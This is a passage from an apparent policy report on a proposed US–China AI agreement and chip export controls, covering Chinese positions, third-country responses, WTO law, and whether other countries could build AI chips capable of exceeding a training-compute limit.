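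Chinese scholars have raised the same concern. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of a centre for AI governance at Fudan University, warned in May against letting a handful of technologically advanced countries run AI governance as a "closed club", and wanted developing countries to take part. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which collected Chinese experts' views around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing, quotes Cai as saying that security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services and the movement of researchers. These are most of what a joint scheme would have to restrict.

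### Why Beijing might help

The same collection contains some support for joint action, mostly on threats that both governments fear. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua University, was concerned that AI could help non-state actors mount cyber and biological attacks. Xiao considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggested cooperating on narrow issues where the two countries' interests overlap. Treasury Secretary Bessent has also named non-state actors as a target of the talks. But officials in Beijing can much more easily defend keeping a model from a criminal group than keeping chips from Egypt, a UN member state that has good relations with China.

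In 2024 the US and China affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, proposed bringing Britain, France and Russia into this agreement, and then taking the principle to the UN. His proposal is closer than the others to a joint scheme, but it relies on persuasion and includes no penalty for a country that declines.

In May, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a foreign-policy institute with links to the Ministry of State Security, argued that only China and the US have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective AI governance. Someone who believed this might accept that the two should also enforce the rules, but the essay did not propose denying chips to governments that stayed away from talks. None of these experts speaks for the Chinese government.

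China's record on nuclear weapons shows that it can join international regimes it once opposed. For years it denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, but it joined in 1992 and later entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It has since kept India, a rival, out of the group on the grounds that India has not signed the treaty, though it builds reactors for Pakistan, a close partner that has not signed either.

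North Korea is the hardest test so far of whether China will help restrict a friendly country. China voted for every round of UN sanctions on North Korea from 2006 to 2017, and its imports from North Korea fell by 88% in 2018 after the Security Council banned most North Korean exports. The lost trade mattered much more to North Korea than to China. But UN investigators later reported that ships were delivering banned North Korean coal in Chinese waters, and in May 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions.

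China enforced sanctions on North Korea most strictly when North Korea was testing nuclear weapons and the US was threatening both war and penalties on Chinese banks. Its cooperation weakened as the immediate danger passed and relations with the US got worse. China would probably treat an AI embargo the same way. It might enforce the embargo well after a frightening incident, then less and less well unless it had another reason to continue.

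### What happened to the H200

The dispute over Nvidia's H200 suggests that neither government currently treats chips mainly as a safety matter. The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Washington banned its sale to China until 2025, when Trump allowed Nvidia to sell it to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would have to pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University reports that these terms increased Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors.

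By May 2026 the US had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Trump said China had not approved the purchases because "they want to develop their own". Two months later a US official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

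Chinese officials then reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should prefer Chinese chips for running trained models. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, under licences that China granted case by case. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each by November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

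Two unnamed sources said that another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. If so, the stockpile had about two thirds as much computing power as the chips Huawei will produce this year. But 600,000 chips would cost nearly $19 billion even at the 2025 price of an H100, and Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China from this family of chips in the third quarter. The stockpile may be smaller than the sources believed, or Nvidia may not have counted all of it as sold.

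Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips to China and expects no more licensed sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia's ties to the US government have also become more visible. When its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on November 23, after a scandal over chips that had probably reached China, the board said senior US officials had advised it. Tatlow (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*, suggested that Nvidia was becoming a more "national" company. That would give Beijing another reason not to depend on Nvidia.

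Restricting the H200 was expensive for Chinese AI companies. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip. Beijing accepted these costs to protect its own chipmakers, which supplied over 41% of the accelerators shipped in China in 2025.

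Beijing can direct which chips ByteDance buys, so it can probably also control where Huawei sells its chips. But the access to American chips that MIRI's draft normally gives members is a weaker incentive for China, because Beijing has already turned away most of the several hundred thousand chips that Washington offered.

### What China would want in return

Xi's main requests when he visited Washington in September included looser chip controls, according to Roytburg. Fudan University calls chips the most easily verified test of whether both sides are sincere about AI talks, and expects China to reject "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. China's handling of the H200 suggests that it would value chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory more than finished accelerators, because the machines and memory would help Chinese companies replace Nvidia.

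Better chipmaking machines and memory are the most dangerous things for Washington to give, because they would let Huawei make more chips, and China would then have more to sell to other countries if the agreement broke down. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in May that it would be "dumb" to sell America's most advanced technology to a country that could copy it and get ahead. Finished chips would add less to China's long-term strength, but Beijing seems to want them less.

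Some concessions would require the US to give up less. It could withdraw its warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere may violate American law. It would probably have to do this anyway, since it could hardly ask China to license Ascend exports while warning that any use of the chips may be illegal. It could also let Huawei compete for customers in countries that had joined the agreement, which would make up for some of its lost sales elsewhere.

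China would also want an equal say in the rules. Cai wrote that it would not accept "being folded passively" into systems that the US alone had defined. MIRI's draft would meet this demand by giving both governments a veto. Any limit would have to apply to American companies as strictly as to Chinese ones. China would also need something to offer its partners, such as cheap rented computing for countries that accepted inspections. It could then tell Pakistan that the agreement provided access on reasonable terms.

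The two governments have lately preferred concessions they can take back, such as the suspensions that end in January, and they could do the same here. Washington might relax some controls for a year at a time and renew the relief only if Huawei had kept to the agreed limits on exports. This would protect the US if China cheated, but Chinese companies would be reluctant to build data centres around chips whose supply might end within months. Fudan's analysts already cite this risk as a reason China is unlikely to rely on American chips.

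China might more readily agree not to fill large orders that the US had refused than to join an embargo or endorse American law. Officials could privately tell Huawei to decline these orders, and Huawei could tell buyers only that the chips were out of stock, which would be believable while it can't meet demand at home. Beijing would avoid a public break with its partners. But a secret promise is hard to verify, and Washington might learn of a forbidden sale only after the chips were running.

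## How third countries respond to chip controls

When the United States restricts chip sales to a country, that country's government can comply, ask for better terms, look for another supplier or fight the restriction in court. Its choice matters for a US–China agreement because the two countries can use chips as leverage only while others depend on their supply.

### The theory of weaponized interdependence

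The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) coined the usual term for this kind of leverage, weaponized interdependence. In their theory, newcomers to an economic network tend to join the exchange or platform that most others already use, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. A competitor then has to persuade many users to switch at the same time.

Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. A small group of European and American banks set it up in the 1970s because they worried about depending on a system owned by the bank that became Citibank. About 500 firms used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without access to it had great difficulty making international payments.

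A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, as it would if cloud providers checked their customers. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect. The government can also cut others off from the hub, as it does when it refuses an export licence. They call this the chokepoint effect.

A government also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies running the hub. The United States could make its internet companies hand over foreigners' data but had no similar means of making them cut off whole countries. It has such means for AI chips, chiefly BIS and the foreign direct product rule. Farrell and Newman add that when several countries control the hubs, those countries may have to act together. The method hardly works in a market like oil, which has many sellers and no hub.

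### Do countries route around the hub?

If one country kept using a hub to pressure others, Farrell and Newman expected the others to isolate themselves from the hub, build alternatives or find hubs of their own to exploit. Countries would stay only while leaving was worse for them than staying. Farrell and Newman thought the United States had most to fear from its allies, which controlled important hubs themselves and had accepted American pressure because they gained more from the system than they lost.

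Two books developed the idea of weaponized interdependence: *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), which added case studies, and *Underground Empire* (2023), which made it accessible to non-specialists, according to The Japan Times (2025). *The Weaponized World Economy*, a later essay in Foreign Affairs, argues that other countries are now doing to the United States what it did to them. China's rare-earth controls are an example.

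The theory has critics. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose earlier work on interdependence Farrell and Newman were answering, argued that global networks have several hubs and that dependence becomes more even over time. Another objection is that companies own the hubs and have their own interests. Oracle, for example, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia and campaigned publicly against the AI Diffusion Rule. The prediction is also hard to disprove because it has no timetable. If a country stays with the hub, the theory's defenders can always say that leaving is still too expensive.

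A dispute between Japan and South Korea is a fairer test than most of how countries respond to export controls. In July 2019 Japan tightened its export licensing for three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. By 2022 South Korea had cut its imports of one of them, hydrogen fluoride, from Japan by more than 80%, using domestic and other foreign suppliers. It made much less progress with photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in printing chips, and Japan still supplied about three quarters of its photoresist imports. Each country had the same motive in both markets, so photoresist was probably just harder to replace, and advanced accelerators are harder to replace than either chemical.

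### Europe and the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule put ten of the EU's 27 members in its most favoured group and capped chip sales to the other 17. The capped countries included Poland and the Baltic states, which are among Washington's most loyal supporters in Europe. The day the rule was announced, two European commissioners objected that the EU was not a security risk to the United States and should be able to buy chips without limits. The rule also conflicted with the EU's single market, in which a company can normally move a server from Germany to Poland as freely as from one German city to another.

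CSIS suggests that Washington may have left out some dependable allies because it doubted their ability to enforce export controls. Some countries in the capped group stood to gain, however. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, including the United Arab Emirates, had already needed a licence for every advanced chip, and the rule gave them ways to buy some without one. Poland saw the same cap as an insult. Its reaction is the better guide to how most countries would respond to an AI agreement, since most can buy chips freely today and would lose something under one.

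CSIS also predicted that capped countries might together develop a modest set of their own chips and models, good enough to reduce their dependence on the United States. Capped countries in Europe responded to the rule by lobbying, and the Trump administration abandoned it before the prediction could be tested.

### Singapore complies

The five countries that BIS added to its licence list in November 2026 have had only a few weeks to respond. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reported that Singapore began by consulting affected companies and American officials. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) then quoted Prime Minister Lawrence Wong as saying that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but can help American officials check how companies there use their chips.

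In June 2025 Singapore let the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspect goods and documents at Megaspeed, a local data-centre company under investigation over its server purchases. A country's willingness to admit inspectors may matter more to an AI agreement than whether it signs, because BIS cannot send them in without the host's permission.

Singapore has a strong commercial reason to help with chip controls. According to figures from 2025, it accounted for 22% of Nvidia's recorded revenue, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. Most of the chips never enter the country. This business depends on Singapore's reputation, which the government defended in a statement quoted in Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). In return for its help, Singapore wants "trusted access" to AI infrastructure, which its digital minister is seeking, according to CNA's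 *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026). The US and Singapore have agreed to work on practical arrangements.

### Malaysia bargains

Malaysia tried to satisfy the US government in advance. In July 2025, its trade ministry began requiring a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still put Malaysia on its list 16 months later. Other governments may conclude that they would gain little by adopting their own controls.

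Malaysia has a large data-centre industry to protect, having attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government said it would notify 117 approved projects of the American requirements and look into alleged re-exports, as Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported. It has also asked Washington which companies are importing Nvidia's chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). This suggests that Malaysia can't enforce its own permit rule without American information.

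Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not on Chinese or other foreign ones, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said the condition was that chips made in Malaysia by American companies could go only to the United States. The November rule contains no such condition, so it is unclear what he thinks Malaysia has accepted.

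Anwar said that if China imposed the same conditions on its own companies, that would be a matter for the companies and not for his government. Under a joint scheme, Washington and Beijing might therefore each restrict their own companies in Malaysia without much resistance. That principle would not cover a Malaysian company that owned its chips. Chinese customers are also important to Malaysia. CSIS cites a projection that ByteDance alone will lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, about 18% of the country's expected data-centre capacity.

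### Brazil considers Huawei

BIS gave no specific evidence against Brazil when it listed the country. The most likely reason, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), is a project under construction at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data centre. The Brazilian government first said it was assessing the effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). In *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, Queiroz (2026) pointed out that these could include delays to a supercomputer the government wants to buy.

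*Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* (Machado da Costa, 2026) reported on December 3 that Serpro, the Brazilian government's IT company, had finished testing Huawei equipment and was negotiating to install it. Serpro may well have started the tests before the American rule, though the move looks like a direct reaction to it. Either way, the rule probably made Huawei's offer more attractive. Brazil can also use the negotiations to seek better terms from Washington, even if it buys few Huawei chips.

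Huawei can supply a government data centre in Brasília, but it could not supply many countries on a large scale. The United Arab Emirates alone hopes to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year to build an AI industry. If these were GB300s, they would have more than twice the computing power of all the Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026.

Thailand and Indonesia are not known to have challenged the November rule.

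### The Netherlands, under pressure from both sides

The Dutch government has often restricted exports as the United States wanted, but insisted on doing so under its own authority. In September 2024, it began requiring Dutch export licences for two of ASML's older chipmaking machines, which had previously needed US licences. The change did not make the machines easier for Chinese customers to buy, but it meant that the Dutch government, rather than the US government, decided whether to grant the licences.

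The Netherlands faced further trouble over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Wingtech was on the US Entity List, and American officials had told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to be exempt from new restrictions on listed companies' subsidiaries. On September 30, a day after BIS published those restrictions, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over Nexperia's major decisions. It cited serious management failures and denied acting on American orders. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers in several countries warned of shortages. The Dutch suspended their order in November.

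A country in this position might welcome a US–China agreement, because the two governments would at least be asking it for the same thing.

### Blocking statutes

A blocking statute forbids a country's companies from obeying a particular foreign law. The EU adopted one in 1996 against American sanctions on foreign companies that did business with Cuba, Iran or Libya. Companies in the EU need the European Commission's permission to comply with the listed American laws, and they can sue to recover losses those laws cause them.

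The EU extended the statute in 2018, when President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions. Most large European companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up its share of a huge gas field, and SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks. These companies were more afraid of losing American customers and banks than of European penalties.

The EU's blocking statute does not cover American chip controls. If it did, ASML could face an American order to refuse a customer and an EU ban on obeying that order. But covering them would do little for a French company that wanted accelerators, because no European law can make Nvidia sell them. Blocking statutes are most useful to countries that supply chips or chipmaking equipment, and the countries most likely to face an AI embargo mostly do not.

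### World Trade Organization law

Countries outside an AI agreement might be able to challenge a chip embargo under WTO rules. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) prohibits most restrictions on exports other than taxes, including those imposed through licences. Article I requires a member that gives one country favourable terms to give them to all members. An embargo on countries outside the agreement would appear to break both rules unless an exception applied.

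The security exception in Article XXI lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or be taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government can judge for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia. It held that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs.

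The United States appealed those rulings. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The rulings therefore never became binding. China complained about American chip controls in December 2022, and there is no known ruling. South Korea took its 2019 dispute with Japan to the WTO, then withdrew the complaint in 2023 when Japan relaxed its controls. A complaint can still be useful in negotiations even if it never produces a ruling.

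A joint embargo would be easier to defend if the Security Council had ordered it, since Article XXI also covers obligations under the UN Charter. Another possible defence is Article XX, which allows measures necessary to protect human life if they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation. The United States and China would have a better case under Article XX if they denied chips only to countries that broke the training limit, rather than to every country that had not signed.

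### Do wider controls use up American leverage?

Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) argues that extending chip controls to third countries would do little except isolate American companies. Its main evidence is China's experience with the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. Washington banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, but by then Beijing had decided not to rely on American permission. Chinese officials had followed a similar strategy with bank cards, keeping Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years while a Chinese network matured.

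The Brookings article's argument is convincing for China but less so for other countries. China had a huge protected market and a chip industry that could replace Nvidia, while Malaysia and Brazil have neither. The article discloses that Google, which designs AI chips and rents them out, is a Brookings donor.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) puts more weight on the unpredictability of US rules. Washington has tightened and relaxed them so often that its partners cannot plan, and the article advises those partners to spread their AI infrastructure among like-minded countries. It also argues that chips are becoming less effective as a chokepoint because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. It proposes combining training thresholds with checks on cloud customers and limits on the use of finished models, coordinated among allies.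 An AI agreement could contain the same measures, but the article expects them to work only while Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them.

Defenders of the controls reply that China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, well before the main American restrictions, and would have pursued independence anyway. They also argue that because Huawei produces few chips, a country that wants a lot of computing still has to buy American ones, even if it dislikes the terms. In their view, the United States gains nothing from this leverage if it never uses it.

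Much of this disagreement is about how long the controls need to work. Brookings quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who thought the AI Diffusion Rule made most sense if transformative AI was three to five years away. Over that period the defenders are probably right, because building a rival supply chain takes longer. But the halt in MIRI's draft treaty could last for decades, and over that long a period the critics are much more persuasive.

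### What a joint front would change

Competition between the United States and China for AI partners gives smaller governments room to bargain. Brazil can negotiate with Huawei because Beijing wants the sale, and CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes Southeast Asia as a growing focus of both countries' efforts to find partners. If the United States and China both refused to sell chips to a country, it would lose most of this bargaining power. It could still approach South Korean or Taiwanese suppliers, or try to make chips itself, but it could no longer threaten to turn to the other superpower.

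Iran's experience suggests that a joint front also helps secure an agreement, even when one country can do the economic damage alone. The Security Council, including China and Russia, tightened sanctions on Iran in 2010, and Europe stopped buying its oil in 2012. Iran's oil exports fell by about half, and in 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme. After 2018 the United States acted largely alone. The exports fell even further, but it got no new agreement. Iran broke the 2015 limits and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%, against the agreed 3.67%. The comparison is imperfect, since Washington also demanded much more from Iran the second time.

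### Two powers keeping a technology for themselves

A joint US–China front would also provoke more resentment. Indian officials used to call the Non-Proliferation Treaty "nuclear apartheid" because it let five countries keep weapons that it denied to others. An AI agreement could be formally fairer, with one training limit for everybody. But the United States and China hold about 82% of the world's AI computing power, and their companies already own models trained above the limit that MIRI proposes. If further training above that limit were banned, nobody else could legally catch up with those companies.

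Exemptions could make this worse. The November rule exempts American-owned companies in the five listed countries. If a joint scheme also exempted Chinese-owned companies, Malaysian data-centre companies would be among the few businesses in Malaysia that needed permission to buy chips. Few countries would have built frontier models anyway, but CSIS observes that telling a country not to try is very different from telling it that it would never have succeeded.

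Supporters of a limit can answer that no country has a right to put everyone else in serious danger. People don't need a neighbour's consent to stop him from storing explosives. This is a good argument for a limit if the danger is as great as they believe, but a poor one for letting two governments set the limit, judge violations and grant exceptions, particularly when companies in both countries profit from the result.

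### A vote and a share

The ozone agreement is a model for sharing decisions. Under the 1987 text, tightening the limits required a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals, which gave the biggest users great influence. In 1990, while India and China were negotiating over whether to join, the members agreed to drop the consumption test and instead require separate majorities of developing and developed countries.

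The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on the training limit. They could more easily share decisions about exceptions, inspection findings and cutting off a country's chip supply. If a cut-off required approval from a majority of the countries without frontier developers, Brazil would have some protection against losing its chips over an unrelated trade dispute. The vote would also slow the response to a real violation, so the two governments would probably want the power to suspend deliveries for a few weeks while the members decided.

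The two governments could also share computing power. One per cent of the world's total would be about 171,000 H100-equivalents, seven times as much as Germany's JUPITER supercomputer. Divided equally among 190 countries, it would give each about 900, enough for a good deal of scientific and medical work. Each country's share could also reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so under a strict limit the two governments would have to rent out computing power under supervision instead of delivering the chips.

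Renting would leave the recipients exposed to the power that Farrell and Newman describe. Nuclear fuel supply raised a similar worry, and in 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency opened a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply is disrupted for political reasons. Several developing countries had distrusted the idea because they feared it would become an excuse to deny them enrichment technology. The agency owns the fuel and releases it under published criteria, so the United States alone cannot veto a delivery. Shared computing would need similar independence, with data centres in several countries and an operator that neither Washington nor Beijing could order to cut off a customer.

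## Whether other countries can make their own AI chips

A country that can neither buy nor rent accelerators could try to make its own. It could design a chip and order it from a foreign factory, build a factory at home and equip it with foreign machines, or learn to make the machines too. In each case, other governments could still stop it:

| What the country does itself | What it still needs from abroad | Governments that could refuse |
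|---|---|---|
| Designs the chip | Design software, a foundry, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging | United States, Taiwan, South Korea |
| Also makes the chip | Chipmaking machines, spare parts, usually HBM | United States, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea |
| Also makes the machines | Specialised parts, such as mirrors and lasers, until it can make those as well | Germany, United States and others |

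No country makes all the machines needed to produce advanced chips. Even the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines made by the Dutch company ASML use mirrors and lasers from Germany and light sources that an ASML subsidiary develops in California. ASML began working on EUV in the 1990s, and chipmakers first used it in mass production in 2019. A country starting from nothing would probably need decades to develop its own EUV machines.

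### Designing a chip for a foreign factory

Designing an AI chip can be quick. Google designed its first TPU, had it manufactured, and installed it in about 15 months, but few countries have a company with engineers comparable to Google's.

The South Korean start-up FuriosaAI took much longer. It first raised money in 2017, and its second chip went into mass production in January 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *FuriosaAI's $620M Bet* (2026). FuriosaAI expects to deliver 20,000 cards in 2026 and more than twice as many in 2027. Each card performs up to 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to ServerNews' *Южнокорейский разработчик ИИ-ускорителей FuriosaAI привлёк $620 млн при оценке $2,9 млрд* (2026). That is about a quarter of an H100's speed, so the 20,000 cards would equal roughly 5,200 H100s.

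In theory, that would be more than enough to exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. But FuriosaAI built the card to run trained models, and training a large model on thousands of them would probably require better software and faster connections between cards. TSMC makes the chip, so the United States could also stop production by ordering TSMC to halt it.

Rebellions, another South Korean start-up, would be harder to cut off because Samsung makes the company's chips in South Korea and supplies their memory. Rebellions planned to start shipping its Rebel100 accelerator in the second half of 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Rebellions readies Rebel100 shipments as AI inference demand grows*). But Samsung still needs foreign chipmaking machines. South Korean designers also have little experience of running their chips at large scale, which *South Korean NPU startups face validation hurdle in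 push for global sales* (Chiang, 2026) describes as a major obstacle to sales abroad.

India is further from making its own AI chips. C-DAC, a government research centre, has $200 million to design a 2-nanometre (nm) GPU by 2030, according to Outlook Business' *India Fast‑Tracks Homegrown 2nm GPU to Rival Nvidia, Targets 2030 Launch*. Smaller numbers mean newer manufacturing processes, which fit more transistors onto a chip. Industry estimates are that designing a chip this advanced costs several hundred million dollars, so the budget looks small. TSMC would make the GPU, as it already makes chips for European designers such as SiPearl in France.

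By March 2026, an Indian subsidy scheme had supported 16 chip designs that went to foreign foundries, and seven had become working chips, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. The most advanced used a 12 nm process at TSMC. These projects are building useful skills, but an embargo would leave the designers without a foundry to make their chips.

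### Building a factory with foreign machines

Japan's Rapidus is trying to go from having no factory to making 2 nm chips in about five years. Eight large Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022. It licensed its process from the American company IBM and bought EUV machines from ASML, so it had help that a country under embargo would not get.

By June 2026 the Japanese government had given Rapidus 2.6 trillion yen, about $16 billion (TechNews, *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資*, 2026). Rapidus had earlier thought it would need about 5 trillion yen to be ready for mass production, but it expects to invest 7 trillion in all (Kyodo News, 2025). In July it had a 2 nm prototype but no customer committed to a large order (James, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, 2026).

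Japan's Rapidus announced on December 3 that some of its chips would not enter production until the year ending March 2029 or later, though it still plans to start making others in the year ending March 2028. Its spokesperson blamed customers' rising technical demands, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). Global Times, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported that the delayed chips are the ones for AI data centres and that Rapidus also has manufacturing problems.

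One of these problems is with SRAM, the fast memory built into the processor, which accelerators need in large amounts. Rapidus has reportedly made working transistors but struggled to combine them into working memory cells (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). Even with willing suppliers and generous funding, Japan will have waited at least six years for its first advanced AI chips from Rapidus. By comparison, TSMC began steady 2 nm production for Apple in the summer of 2026.

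India's first large chip factory, at Dholera in Gujarat, is much less ambitious. Tata Electronics is building it with the Taiwanese foundry PSMC for $10.7 billion, and the Indian government has agreed to pay up to half, according to Outlook Business. Commercial production has slipped from the end of 2026 to mid-2028, and the factory will mostly make 90 nm chips at first, according to TrendForce's *Tata’s India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026). Leading chipmakers reached 90 nm in about 2004. Tata says it always planned to start with older processes and later add 28 nm, the most advanced process its deal with PSMC covers.

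In July 2026, India approved another 1.275 trillion rupees for its chip industry, according to *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, PIB. That is more than the total cost of the Dholera chip factory, but India has announced no plan for a factory that could make leading accelerators.

Europe has ASML but few advanced factories. TSMC and three European companies are building a factory in Dresden for about €10 billion. It should start production around the end of 2027, using processes between 28 nm and 12 nm to make chips mainly for cars and industry. Intel cancelled plans for a far more advanced factory in Magdeburg in 2025, despite an offer of about €10 billion in German subsidies. Intel's factory in Ireland uses EUV machines, but as an American company, Intel would have to obey orders from the US government.

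### What China achieved without its old suppliers

China is the best evidence of how far a large country can get in chipmaking when others refuse to help. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had already been making chips for nearly two decades when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and it began producing 14 nm chips later that year. By 2023 it was supplying Huawei with 7 nm phone processors, about five years after TSMC reached that level. TechInsights examined a newer SMIC process in late 2025 and found that it still fell short of the 5 nm process TSMC introduced in 2020.

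This progress was expensive. China has put about 690 billion yuan, nearly $100 billion, into three national chip funds since 2014. Chipmakers in China, some of them foreign-owned, bought roughly $160 billion of equipment between 2020 and 2024, according to figures from the industry association SEMI. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for comparable advanced chips, and that its yield, the share of chips that work, was less than a third of TSMC's.

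Much of that equipment came from abroad. SMIC made its 7 nm chips with ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines, which the Netherlands still allowed it to buy. China therefore shows what a country can do without the newest machines, but doing without any foreign machines would be much harder.

China still has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine that can make chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. China is also short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is one reason Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's.

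A smaller country would find this harder. From 2020 to 2024, China spent the equivalent of more than a third of Malaysia's annual economic output on chipmaking equipment, and Malaysia's domestic market could not keep several advanced factories busy. If the Netherlands and Japan joined an embargo on machines, ten years would be an optimistic estimate of how long such a country would need to make chips like the H100, and most would probably never try.

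China could shorten that time by supplying chipmaking equipment. Its toolmakers, including Naura and AMEC, already sell machines for etching and coating wafers, and they are improving quickly because Chinese factories need substitutes for American tools. An agreement would have to restrict these machines as well as Huawei's chips. Otherwise, an embargoed country could buy much of the equipment for an older-generation factory from China.

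### How far older chips could go

A developer could exceed a strict limit on training compute using chips less advanced than the H100. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on Nvidia V100 chips with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a third of the limit in MIRI's draft. TSMC made the V100 with a 12 nm process, an improved version of its 16 nm process. A country with a 14 nm factory could try to make a similar chip.

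The V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second and uses 300 watts. An H100 performs about 990 trillion, so roughly 7,900 V100s would match 1,000 H100s.

A 28 nm chip of the same size would have about half as many transistors and run more slowly. Suppose it performs 40 trillion operations per second at the same power. This seems reasonable because Google's first TPU, also a 28 nm chip, could do 23 trillion 16-bit operations per second at less than half the V100's size. However, the TPU worked only with whole numbers, which take less circuitry than the numbers used in training.

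The table also assumes that servers and cooling use as much power as the chips themselves, that each chip costs $4,000, including its memory and its share of a server, and that each wafer yields 30 working chips. The H100 price comes from MIRI's draft.

| | H100 | 14 nm chip | 28 nm chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 1,000 | 7,900 | 25,000 |
| Total power | 1.4 MW | 5 MW | 15 MW |
| Wafers | – | 260 | 830 |
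| Hardware cost | $31 million | $32 million | $100 million |
| Design cost | – | About $100 million | About $50 million |

A medium-sized government could easily afford these costs if it already had a suitable factory. At Dholera's planned capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, according to PMIndia, the wafers would take about half a day to make once the factory could produce 28 nm chips. Making the chips at 90 nm, where Dholera will start, makes little sense because the country would need at least 250,000 of them and 150 MW of power.

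The estimate leaves out some difficulties. The V100 uses HBM, and a country without it would have to use slower ordinary memory. Connecting 25,000 chips is much harder than connecting 1,000, and Huawei's experience shows that poor software can ruin a training run on good hardware. If the old chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed instead of half, the run would take about seven weeks instead of a little over three. That delay would hardly matter to a government that had spent two or three years developing the chip.

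American chip rules are not designed to stop this. The V100's total processing performance is 2,000 and the 28 nm chip's would be 640, both well below the 4,800 at which a data-centre chip automatically counts as an advanced accelerator. The V100 also has 21 billion transistors, below the 30 billion at which BIS becomes suspicious of chips from modern foundries. BIS could lower its thresholds, but one low enough to cover the 28 nm chip would also cover many graphics cards for video games.

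Factories in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Singapore, Germany and France can already make chips at 28 nm or better. France could therefore exceed a strict training limit using chips made at home, although its factories would still need foreign parts and servicing.

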